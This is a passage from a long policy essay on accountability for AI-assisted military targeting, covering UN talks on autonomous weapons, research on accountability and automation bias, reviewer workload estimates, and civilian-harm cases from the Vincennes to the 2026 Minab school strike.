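American and Russian diplomats then rewrote much of it in the last fifteen hours, according to a Washington Post investigation. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026), citing the investigation, reports that they removed the requirement for weapons to operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a summary for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, adds that a requirement for people to review AI-selected targets before a strike was also removed. The UN cameras were off and civil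 society observers had left the room. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up. Some of the deleted provisions resembled parts of the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09, which President Trump had ordered the department to revise.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Traceability had less support than predictability, so it was probably dropped as well. The chair, In den Bosch, presented the report a week later (transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). The chair spoke of a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and likely effects, but did not mention traceability.

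The surviving text contains nothing an inspector could use. Before the adoption, Türkiye stated that the elements create no new legal obligations and do not require states to share source code or training data, according to the United Nations transcript. No state at that meeting had proposed a foreign inspector, so Türkiye was ruling out something much milder than the Gubrud and Altmann scheme.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

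The convention's review conference in November 2026 had to decide what to do with the report. Many states thought it was good enough to start negotiating a treaty. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70 supporters by early September, up from 42 a year before. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) agreed that the text, though it understated the progress of the talks, was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

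Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a binding protocol. According to Jurist, a legal news service, campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law already covers these weapons. At the preparatory meeting in September, China had asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept, and Britain had wanted to keep the work within the convention without calling for a treaty.

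*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. Løvold works for Lex International, an organisation that campaigns for a treaty, but the changes in wording are easy to follow. The proposal was originally to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By the last night, the protocol had become "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning on 21 November, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

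The experts will therefore keep meeting in 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument by consensus. States will decide only afterwards whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate, and Løvold concluded that states serious about a treaty would have to pursue it elsewhere.

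A treaty among willing states could come sooner and contain stricter rules. But if the United States, Russia and China stayed out, its inspectors could check consoles only in the states whose drones cause their neighbours the least concern. The Geneva process includes the states that matter most, but each of them can veto inspection.

### Is self-reporting better than nothing?

States respect some rules that nobody verifies. Gubrud and Altmann mention bans on expanding bullets, on fragments that X-rays can't detect, and on blinding lasers. For landmines and cluster munitions, a network of non-governmental organisations publishes reports on each country and has become the accepted monitor, though it has no official power to inspect. Voluntary reports on military AI could develop similarly. States would publish their policies, compare how they review weapons, and gradually come to expect certain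 records from each other.

Fujimoto and Benz suggest it may be too early for AI arms control, and point to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of limits. Some of these measures are already in use around the Geneva talks. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists four workshops during the last session where delegates could work through realistic scenarios with autonomous weapons and the legal questions they raise. Officials who have discussed the same invented attack are more likely to agree on what should be recorded about a real one.

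Records can also help the state that keeps them. Suppose a drone crosses a border by mistake and destroys a customs post. Its owner blames a navigation fault, but the neighbour suspects a deliberate attack. If the owner had sealed the flight record with an outside body before anyone complained, it could show the neighbour the relevant minutes and perhaps prevent retaliation. Gubrud and Altmann expected states to accept their scheme partly because it would let them refute false accusations.

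But campaigners can monitor a ban on blinding lasers or landmines from the outside much more easily than a promise of human control. A blinded soldier is evidence that someone used a forbidden weapon, while an autonomous drone leaves the same wounds as a piloted one. Self-reporting also lets a state publish an impressive policy and keep no usable records, and the policy may then protect it from criticism.

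The experts could reduce that danger in 2027 and 2028 with a fairly modest text that lists the minimum fields of a decision record, sets a retention period, and asks each state to deposit hashes with one of its own courts or parliaments. States would report to each other only that they had done so. Foreigners would not enter command posts or read records, although an investigator with access could later check whether the state had kept its word. The text would still need Russia's consent, and Russia has already objected to a paragraph asking states to investigate themselves.

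## Does having to justify the process make people decide better?

Decision records might be worth keeping even if no foreign inspector reads them. An analyst who expects to explain a nomination may examine the evidence more carefully and notice the report of children at the house before the strike. Psychologists have tested this idea for decades, mostly on students and civilian volunteers. Accountability helped in some experiments, made no difference in others, and sometimes made decisions worse.

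### When an audience helps

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research on accountability in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). They concluded that having to explain oneself leads to more careful, self-critical thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. Before they form an opinion, people must know that they will have to explain it, and they must not know which answer the audience would prefer. The audience must be well informed, be entitled to ask, and care about accuracy and about how people reached their judgment.

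People who have to justify their decisions can satisfy an audience without thinking harder. In the experiment reported in *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability*, people who knew the audience's views moved towards them, and people who had already committed themselves concentrated on defending their position. Those who had made no commitment and didn't know the audience's views tried to anticipate objections. Tetlock told the journalist Beck (2017) that accountability "virtually always influences how people make decisions, but it's not always good".

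A commander usually knows what headquarters wants. If headquarters praises the units that strike the most targets, having to report to it will probably encourage the commander to approve strikes. A commander who learns of the review only after a strike already has a decision to defend. A force would do better to announce the review before the operation and assign it to someone whose opinion of a particular target the commander can't guess, such as an inspector general.

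Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) compared process with outcome accountability in experiments where people judged the attitudes of others. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017) reports that participants who had to justify their process were better calibrated, meaning their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. But they also used irrelevant information more often and were no more accurate than participants who were not held accountable. Outcome accountability seemed to reduce complex thinking. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared it to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, which adds pressure without advice on how to succeed.

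### Simple rules and complicated cases

The effect of process accountability also depends on the type of task. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, ran three studies in which people made judgments from several clues. Process accountability produced better judgments than outcome accountability when each clue counted for a fixed amount, but not when the meaning of one clue depended on the others. Having to explain a judgment seems to help people weigh clues one by one, but people often solve complicated cases by comparing them with cases they remember.

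Targeting involves both simple and difficult tasks. Checking whether a building is on the no-strike list, or whether the commander had the authority to approve the strike, is fairly simple. Judging what armed men are doing at a house is much harder, because near the front line their presence could indicate a command post, while elsewhere it could indicate a police station or a wedding.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested whether people make better judgments when they have to explain them. In the first of two experiments, 144 people in Berlin estimated the toxicity of invented bugs from the bugs' legs, antennae, wings and spots. They practised on 250 pictures. After 20 of these, chosen at random, one group had to write an explanation that would let a stranger reach the same estimate. In this experiment, each feature's effect on toxicity depended on other features. The second experiment, with 110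 people in Basel, used features whose effects added up.

Explaining did not improve accuracy in either experiment. On a scale from 0 to 50, the average error on new bugs in the first experiment was 6.2 points with explanations and 5.5 without. In the second, it was 6.2 with explanations and 5.8 without. Statistical tests favoured the view that explaining made no difference to accuracy. Its only effect was to make people less confident immediately afterwards. In the second experiment, people who gave better reasons were not noticeably more accurate, so an investigator shouldn't treat a well-written reason for a strike as proof of good judgment.

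Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that process accountability may have looked good in earlier studies because outcome accountability made the comparison group perform worse. But their own test put little pressure on the people who wrote explanations, who faced no interview and had only a chance of winning a €50 voucher. Every participant also earned money for accuracy. An officer who might lose a command would presumably take the explanation more seriously.

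### A ten-month test

The largest experiment reached the opposite conclusion about outcomes. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) followed 1,850 volunteers in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. From August 2014 to June 2015, they estimated the probability of events such as a North Korean long-range missile test. They could answer up to 137 questions and update their forecasts at any time.

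All the main groups received the same training in good forecasting habits, such as checking how often similar events had happened before. Chang and colleagues then randomly assigned people to three conditions. The outcome group was accountable only for accuracy, the process group for its methods, and the combined group for both equally. Half of each process score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often, and half from other trained forecasters' ratings of the written explanations.

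The measure of accuracy was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. Someone who gives an event a 75 percent chance and sees it happen scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. Zero is a perfect score and 2 is the worst. The table shows the scores for each group's average forecast. The last column gives the probability someone would have to assign to the right answer on every yes-or-no question to get the same score.

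| Accountable for | Brier score | Equivalent probability for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 63% |
| Both | 0.297 | 61% |
| Process | 0.330 | 59% |
| Nothing | 0.411 | 55% |

The last row is less reliable because those forecasters were recruited separately and had no training. Their lack of training probably doesn't explain their result, though, since an untrained group that was held accountable for outcomes scored 0.269.

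Individual forecasters in the process and outcome groups did about equally well on early questions, but the outcome group pulled ahead on later ones. Chang and colleagues had expected this because people who answer for their methods have a reason to keep to standard practice, while people who answer for results can experiment and learn. The process group was better at sharing what it knew. Its explanations led readers to change their forecasts 10.6 percent of the time, versus 8.2 percent for the outcome group, and such changes improved accuracy in 85 percent of cases. The combined group was nearly as persuasive as the process group, and its individual members were about as accurate as the outcome group's.

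The design of the comparison somewhat favoured outcome accountability. The outcome group received accuracy scores whenever a question closed, about three times a month, while the process group learned what had happened but got its detailed accuracy scores only at the end. Some of the outcome group's advantage may therefore have come from better feedback.

### Why the results differ, and what carries over to targeting

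In a book chapter on intelligence analysis, the National Academies call accountability an umbrella term for a "complex bundle of variables", which helps explain the disagreement. The earlier experiments mostly lasted a single session and used stable tasks with known answers. Judging people on outcomes may then only make them nervous, because they have no time to learn from results. Participants in the tournament had ten months to learn, in a changing world where standard methods could not cover everything.

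A war is more like the forecasting tournament in its uncertainty, but it often lacks the tournament's feedback. A forecaster finds out by June whether North Korea tested a missile, while a commander may never find out who was in a house the force struck. The force learns even less about the target nominations it rejected. A commander who answers only for known outcomes might learn to prefer strikes that nobody can investigate.

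A force also cannot let commanders learn by trial and error when the errors kill people. Exercises suit outcome accountability better because the organisers know which targets are real and can score every decision the same day. In operations, a combined system seems most sensible. The force would judge how commanders checked their targets and also put real effort into finding out whom the strikes killed. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (2015) notes that most real accountability systems already combine process and outcome accountability.

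### People who follow the machine

Unlike these experiments, one that Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report for NASA, gave people advice from a machine. Eighty students completed a simulated flight, tracking a moving circle, watching gauges and reporting when they passed points on a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events and gave instructions. Skitka told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges never were.

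The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, or 41 percent, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3 percent. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average, or 65 percent of the time. They did this even though they underestimated the aid's reliability. Surveys of whether officers trust AI, such as the one in Lushenko's *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), may therefore poorly predict what officers do under pressure.

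Telling people that they are accountable does not reliably stop them from relying too much on automation. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues varied how accountable professional pilots were for their use of automation in a flight simulator, and found no significant effect on performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. In a later experiment with students, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) did reduce errors by holding people accountable for accuracy or overall performance.

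In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide within seconds whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. After AI advice, people who knew least about AI switched their answers 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with some background and 16 percent for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI may make people trust it too much, although switching wasn't always a mistake, since the advice was often right.

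Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and the comparison group 9.0 percent. In only those rounds where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates are about 8 and 18 percent. The cadets also responded more to information about how well developers had tested the system. These results are encouraging, but the study can't establish that military training caused the differences.

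Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 percent of the time. That figure looks too high, because the number of rounds suggests that it includes people who had the right answer from the start and so had nothing to change. Unjustified distrust is still dangerous. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting correct information from the ship's combat system.

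The figure was 8 percent for the cadets and 65 percent for Skitka's students, but the two groups worked under different conditions. The cadets looked at one aircraft at a time and gave their own answer before they saw the advice, much as the analyst did in the 14:02 note in the record of the house. The students had several tasks at once and an aid that was nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate. A busy targeting cell with good software would probably work under conditions closer to the students'.

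Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) got a much worse result in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In a simulation, participants classified people as civilians or enemy fighters and decided whether to kill them. When a robot disagreed at random, participants usually reversed their decisions. The images were deliberately ambiguous, so participants had less reason than the cadets to trust their own judgment.

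Experts may be less prone to automation bias when they do their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Those four all tested experts on realistic tasks, while five of the nine used online workers with little stake in the result. Working conditions also matter. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* traces the bias to organisations and technical design as well as to users, and a headquarters that rewards speed can make a good analyst careless.

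Suppose software makes 1,000 nominations and 50 are wrong. Reviewers who accept wrong advice as often as the cadets did would approve about four of the 50. At the students' rate, they would approve about 33. In both cases, the record would show that a human had approved every strike. Neither rate comes from real targeting.

### How long is there for each target?

In the 2026 war with Iran, the United States reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Just Security describes this as ten times the number the military could process before it had Maven. A single reviewer working without a break would have had about 86 seconds for each target, close to the 80 seconds the commander spent on the house.

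Each day, reviewing 1,000 targets for 30 minutes each would take 500 hours of work. That would require about 21 reviewers on duty at all times, or 63 people working eight-hour shifts. They could review 1,008 targets a day, only eight more than the normal load. If 50 extra nominations arrived, clearing the backlog would take about six days, and reviewers would be tempted to hurry.

The later pace was slower. Airwars' count of 17,000 American and Israeli targets in 40 days averages one every 203 seconds. At that rate, a 30-minute review of each target would need nine people working around the clock. That is a small number for a large military, so it could have checked each target properly. The public doesn't know how many reviewers there were, how long they took or how many nominations they rejected. Staff may also have checked many of the first day's targets weeks or months before the war,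 in which case they had far more than 86 seconds for each. But a target checked in January may have become a shelter by the end of February.

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The experiments support that warning in general, but they don't show that any particular strike in Iran went unchecked. To judge that, Congress would need staffing and timing figures from the department. Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, urge members to question defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians. Members could start by asking how many reviewers work each shift, because officials could answer without revealing any targets.

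### The dispute over Lavender

The best-known claim about review times concerns Israel's Lavender system. In April 2024, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that early in the Gaza war, Lavender marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Staff reportedly often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man, even though they knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

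The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and pointed to its directives on checking each target. Kahn and colleagues also think reports that reviews lasted only seconds were "likely incorrect", citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

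The two accounts imply different amounts of work, though arithmetic alone can't establish which is right. At 20 seconds a name, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. At 30 minutes a name, the list would take 18,500 hours, or nearly nine years of full-time work for one person and about six weeks for 75 people. A military could find 75 analysts if it considered the work important, so the length of the list alone doesn't prove that reviews were hasty.

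If Kahn and colleagues are right, the more important decision was where to set the threshold, and it was made before any analyst saw a name. Suppose a stricter threshold produces 10,000 names, of which 5 percent are wrong, and a looser one produces 20,000, of which 10 percent are wrong. With the looser threshold, 2,000 people are wrongly marked instead of 500. An inquiry that timed only the analysts would miss this and could blame junior staff for a risk their commanders had accepted.

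### Using the saved time for checking

Software could also give people more time to think. According to Kahn and colleagues, about twenty people using Maven in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting operation in the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. Suppose that preparing a target file by hand takes four hours and software cuts this to 20 minutes. In those four hours, an analyst could now finish three files and spend an hour on each looking for reasons not to strike, or finish twelve with no extra checking. The tenfold rise in Iran suggests that the US military used much of the gain to strike more targets.

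AI could also reduce civilian harm directly. A program can search every file for signs of children, including files that a tired analyst would not reopen, and it could have put the report about the house at the top of the commander's screen. Skitka's students got about 89 of 100 events right with the aid and 84 without it, despite the errors it caused. But they became much worse at noticing events the aid missed, and they did no better at their other task, tracking. A force that relies on software to find civilians would still need people to search some of the files in which the software found none.

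Assaad and Dorsey accept that properly constrained AI might improve humanitarian outcomes, but say that reports from Gaza suggest the opposite. They also say that Lavender and Gospel, another Israeli targeting system, could in principle pass a weapons review, because the problem is less their design than the speed and volume of their use. A force that says AI has given its staff more time to protect civilians could support that claim from its own records by publishing the average time spent on each nomination and the share rejected, before and after it adopted the software.

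## When strikes went wrong, did the records lead to accountability?

A military can keep good records without acting on them. Four attacks that killed civilians, and a large set of Pentagon files on other strikes, show how often records have led to an explanation, a punishment or a payment. All the cases are American, partly because the United States discloses more than most countries. Nobody has shown publicly that AI caused any of the deaths, but the investigators needed the same kinds of records they would need after an AI-assisted strike.

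### An airliner over the Persian Gulf

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military and civilian aircraft shared. The ship's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. About seven minutes after take-off, they shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

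The ship had recorded the whole flight on the tapes of its Aegis combat system, which combined radar data with information from other sensors. The Navy sent the tapes to a laboratory in Virginia, keeping track of who handled them. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988), they showed the aircraft's position, speed and signals second by second, as well as which buttons each operator had pressed and what data each console had made available. The tapes therefore contained much of what a modern decision record should, and they contradicted the report the ship had sent after the attack.

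| | Ship's report | Ship's tapes |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 7,800 feet | 13,500 feet when the missiles hit |
| Movement | Descending | Climbing from take-off until the missiles hit |
| Speed | 445 knots | 383 knots |
| Identification code | Military, matching an Iranian F-14 | Civilian |

The tapes also helped explain some of the mistakes. The airliner did pass through 7,800 feet as it fell towards the sea, 33 seconds after the missiles hit. The military code probably came from an aircraft on the ground, because an operator had left the identification equipment aimed at Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away.

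Investigators had more trouble with the spoken reports that the aircraft was descending, which reached the captain in the last half-minute before he decided to fire. For these, the investigators relied on the crew's memory. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought an operator might have misread the display, or might have read out the distance, which others mistook for the altitude. Medical experts suggested that under stress the operator had unconsciously made the data fit an expected attack.

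The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives a different explanation. The computer had changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and given the old number to an American jet. When the captain asked about 4474, someone correctly answered that the jet was descending at 450 knots. Fogarty's timeline shows a track 4474 about 110 nautical miles away, flying at 448 knots, but he concluded that the data link had not confused the airliner with another aircraft. A recording of the captain's question and the answer would probably have settled which explanation was right.

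The case also raises the problem, discussed earlier, of what information counts as available to a commander. The correct altitude was on a console directly in front of the captain's air-warfare adviser, but the adviser passed on the false reports without checking the console. Fogarty judged the captain by what the captain had heard, called his decision to fire prudent, and recommended no discipline for anyone. The report nevertheless says that the captain might not have fired if the ship's data had been his only source of information.

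Fogarty's superiors drew different conclusions from the same evidence. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal and sent the adviser a letter of censure. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the altitude would have changed the decision. Crowe also argued that such letters are meant to be private, which was no longer possible after so much publicity. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had the letter withdrawn.

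There were good reasons for leniency. The captain had less than four minutes after learning of the aircraft, one of the ship's guns had jammed, and the ship was turning hard at 30 knots during a battle. But the tapes showed that a particular officer had failed to make a specific check, and the officer's superiors decided that even a private letter was too harsh.

The public learned the main facts fairly quickly. In July, the Los Angeles Times' *Key Questions Remain as Iran Air Probe Nears End* still treated it as an open question whether the airliner had been descending, as officials had suggested. In a 53-page unclassified report released on 19 August, 47 days after the attack, the Pentagon said it had not. By then, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the United States had apologised and told Iran it would offer compensation. In 1996, it agreed to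 pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims in a settlement that ended a case at the International Court of Justice.

### A hospital in Kunduz

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital that the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) ran in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The attack lasted about half an hour and killed 42 people. Afghan forces had asked for a strike on a building the Taliban had seized a few hundred metres away.

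US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, reconstructed the attack from recordings, message logs and interviews. The crew had taken off in a hurry without loading the no-strike list, and a data link failed, so they could not receive information in flight. After they moved away to avoid a suspected missile, the coordinates of the intended target led their sensors to an empty field. They then looked for a building that matched a spoken description and chose the hospital.

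About a minute before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters. Staff there had access to a no-strike list that included the hospital, but did not notice the match. MSF staff called American officers soon after the attack began, but the gunship kept firing for more than ten minutes.

In April 2016, Central Command published a redacted report of about 3,000 pages. It concluded that some personnel had failed to comply with the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but that the attack was not a war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. The military disciplined 16 people, including a general, with measures such as removal from command and letters of reprimand, but brought no criminal charges. Families received about $6,000 for each person killed, and injured people received about $3,000.

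This is the clearest example of records helping to bring consequences. The crew's message and the no-strike list together showed that headquarters had the information. The records also distinguished the crew's mistakes from those of the staff on the ground.

MSF was also an unusually powerful victim. It had given the military the hospital's coordinates days before the attack, logged its calls during it, and could get the attention of governments and newspapers around the world. It still did not get the independent inquiry it requested from an international fact-finding commission, because the American and Afghan governments never gave the required consent.

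### A car in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine other civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a bomb at the airport had killed 13 American service members, and the military expected another attack. Analysts had followed Ahmadi's car for about eight hours and mistaken water containers in it for explosives.

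The Pentagon first said it had stopped an imminent attack, and General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the strike "righteous". New York Times journalists interviewed Ahmadi's relatives and colleagues and obtained security camera footage from his office that showed him filling containers with water. They published their findings on 10 September. A week later, the Pentagon admitted it had killed only civilians.

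The military had contrary evidence from the start. Investigation files that the newspaper later obtained through a lawsuit show that analysts reported possible civilian casualties within minutes. Within about three hours, they had assessed that at least three children were dead. A reviewer with access to those files could have corrected the public account on the first day, without the security camera footage.

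An inspector general found no violation of the law, but blamed both mistakes in carrying out the strike and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence as support for what one already believes. The review also found that the drone video showed a child near the car about two minutes before the launch. According to Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, the inspector general did not release the report because it was classified. The public therefore could not check whether any analyst had questioned the interpretation, or what happened to any objection.

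The article also raises a "very real possibility" that software flagged the car because its movements matched those of past car bombers. It gives no direct evidence for this and says it is impossible to know how the military selected the target. A record showing whether a person or a program first marked the car would answer the question.

In December 2021, the Pentagon decided not to punish anyone. The following April, the family's lawyer told senators that the survivors had received no payments or other amends (Shamsi, 2022, *Answers to Questions for the Record of The Senate Judiciary Committee*). They were still in Afghanistan, though the government had promised months earlier to evacuate them.

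### What 1,311 files showed

The Kabul strike happened in a capital city that many journalists were watching. Starting in 2017, the New York Times journalist Azmat Khan filed Freedom of Information Act requests for the Pentagon's internal assessments of civilian-casualty claims, to find out how it dealt with less famous cases. The newspaper also sued to obtain the assessments. By December 2021, it had received 1,311 of at least 2,866 assessments covering airstrikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018.

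The military had accepted 216 of the 1,311 claims as credible, or about one in six. Some of the others may have been false or about strikes by other countries. But the files recorded only one visit to the site of a strike and only two cases in which investigators interviewed survivors or witnesses, which is a weak basis for rejecting most of the claims.

Shamsi points out that an investigation based only on the military's own sources uses "essentially" the same information as the original strike. A reviewer who only rewatches the same video will still not see anyone who was indoors. Shamsi also cites the newspaper's finding that the Pentagon had sometimes dismissed claims without doing a simple internet search.

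Khan also visited about 100 strike sites. The military had blamed misidentified targets in only about 4 percent of the cases it accepted, while the newspaper found misidentification in 17 percent of the incidents it investigated on the ground. The two groups of strikes were not identical, so the difference does not directly measure how often the military was wrong. But a reviewer who uses the attacker's own information is likely to repeat this kind of mistake.

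None of the files included a finding of wrongdoing or a disciplinary action. These assessments mainly determined whether a claim was credible, so some discipline could have been recorded elsewhere. The newspaper also found fewer than a dozen condolence payments. Congress had authorized the military to make such payments without admitting legal liability, but Shamsi explains that there was no standard policy and individual commanders decided whether to make them.

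Related reporting found problems with the records themselves. A Times investigation of a secret American strike unit in Syria reported that the unit sometimes turned drone cameras away from a target just before an attack, which would have prevented the drone from recording who died. According to a senator's summary of the reporting, commanders also classified some strikes as collective self-defence to avoid a more demanding approval process. A reviewer could not detect this from a log entry that read only "self-defence", and would also need the facts that had supposedly made the strike urgent.

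Stephen Pomper, a former White House official, told the same Senate committee that the public had learned of a series of failures in Afghanistan and Syria only because journalists uncovered them (Pomper, 2022, *Targeted Killing and the Rule of Law*). The United States had relevant files in many of these cases but had not used them to correct the public record.

### A school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab. An Associated Press investigation concluded that at least one American missile had struck it. There is no final death toll. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, most of them children, while later press accounts put the number of children killed at about 120.

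In September, a fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission ruled out an errant missile and accidental damage from an attack on a nearby Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. It found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires.

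The White House and the State Department rejected the report and accused the council of bias. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) notes that the same report accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity, so it is hard to argue that the mission favored Tehran. Without the American targeting files, however, the mission could determine where the missile was meant to land but not what the people who chose that point believed was there.

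Press accounts offer an explanation. Just Security cites reports that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. ИноСМИ's *Обо всем знали* (2026), a Russian translation of a Wall Street Journal article, says investigators found an analyst's warning that nobody had acted on. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military had delayed a related review of its intelligence. These accounts are consistent, but they rely largely on unnamed officials, who may be trying to shift blame to another office.

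The role of AI is even less certain. The military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System in the campaign, and Newsweek reported in November that some accounts blamed over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). That could well be true if people had left the school listed as a military building in a database and the software merely displayed the entry. An investigator would still want to know whether the display showed the entry's age and whether the software had ranked the building as a target, and a few records could settle most of these disputes.

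| Disputed point | Record that would help settle it |
|---|---|
| What did the military think the building was? | The target file, with the date and source of every entry and image |
| Who knew about the warning? | The analyst's message, its recipients, when they opened it and what they replied |
| Did anyone check the no-strike list? | The version of the list, the coordinates compared with it and the result |
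| Did AI propose or rank the target? | The software's log, including the model version, its input and its output |
| Who approved the strike, and on what information? | The approval, the delegation behind it and the screen as the approver saw it |

Depending on the answers, different people could be responsible. If the warning never left an intelligence office, an investigator would look at that office and its procedures. If the commander had read it ten minutes before approving the strike, the investigator would have to ask why the commander went ahead. If the software had failed to attach the warning to the target file, the people who designed, tested and accepted the software would bear some of the responsibility.

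The Pentagon started an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. On 13 July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress were calling for the findings to be published. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) covered reports that the Pentagon would withhold them until after the midterm elections on 3 November. According to Newsweek, the Pentagon had still not released anything by 26 November, 271 days after the strike.

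Investigators sometimes need to keep evidence secret while they question witnesses or prepare charges, and the target file may reveal intelligence sources. But in 1988 the Pentagon removed the secret passages from the Vincennes report and published the rest within seven weeks, while the United States still had warships in the Gulf. For the school strike, the Pentagon could at least say what the military had thought the building was and when anyone last checked.

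### Where accountability broke down

The cases differ most in what the public was able to see and in what happened to the people involved.

| Case | Main records | What the public received | Discipline | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | System tapes and testimony | A 53-page report after 47 days | One letter of censure, later withdrawn | $61.8 million for Iranian families, agreed in 1996 |
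| Kunduz | Recordings, message logs and interviews | A redacted report after 209 days | 16 people, no criminal charges | About $6,000 per death and $3,000 per injury |
| Kabul | Drone video and internal assessments | A summary, then video and redacted files after lawsuits | None | None by April 2022 |
| 1,311 casualty files | Assessments based mostly on military sources | The files, after requests and lawsuits | None in the files | Fewer than a dozen |
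| Minab | Unknown outside the government | No findings by 26 November 2026 | None announced | None announced |

In the Vincennes, Kunduz and Kabul cases, investigators had enough evidence to establish that the target was civilian and how the main mistakes occurred. They lacked some useful evidence, such as a reliable account of what the Vincennes crew said to each other, but missing records were not the main obstacle to accountability. For the casualty files, by contrast, investigators rarely collected evidence at the site, so many files could not have shown who had died, however carefully the military preserved them.

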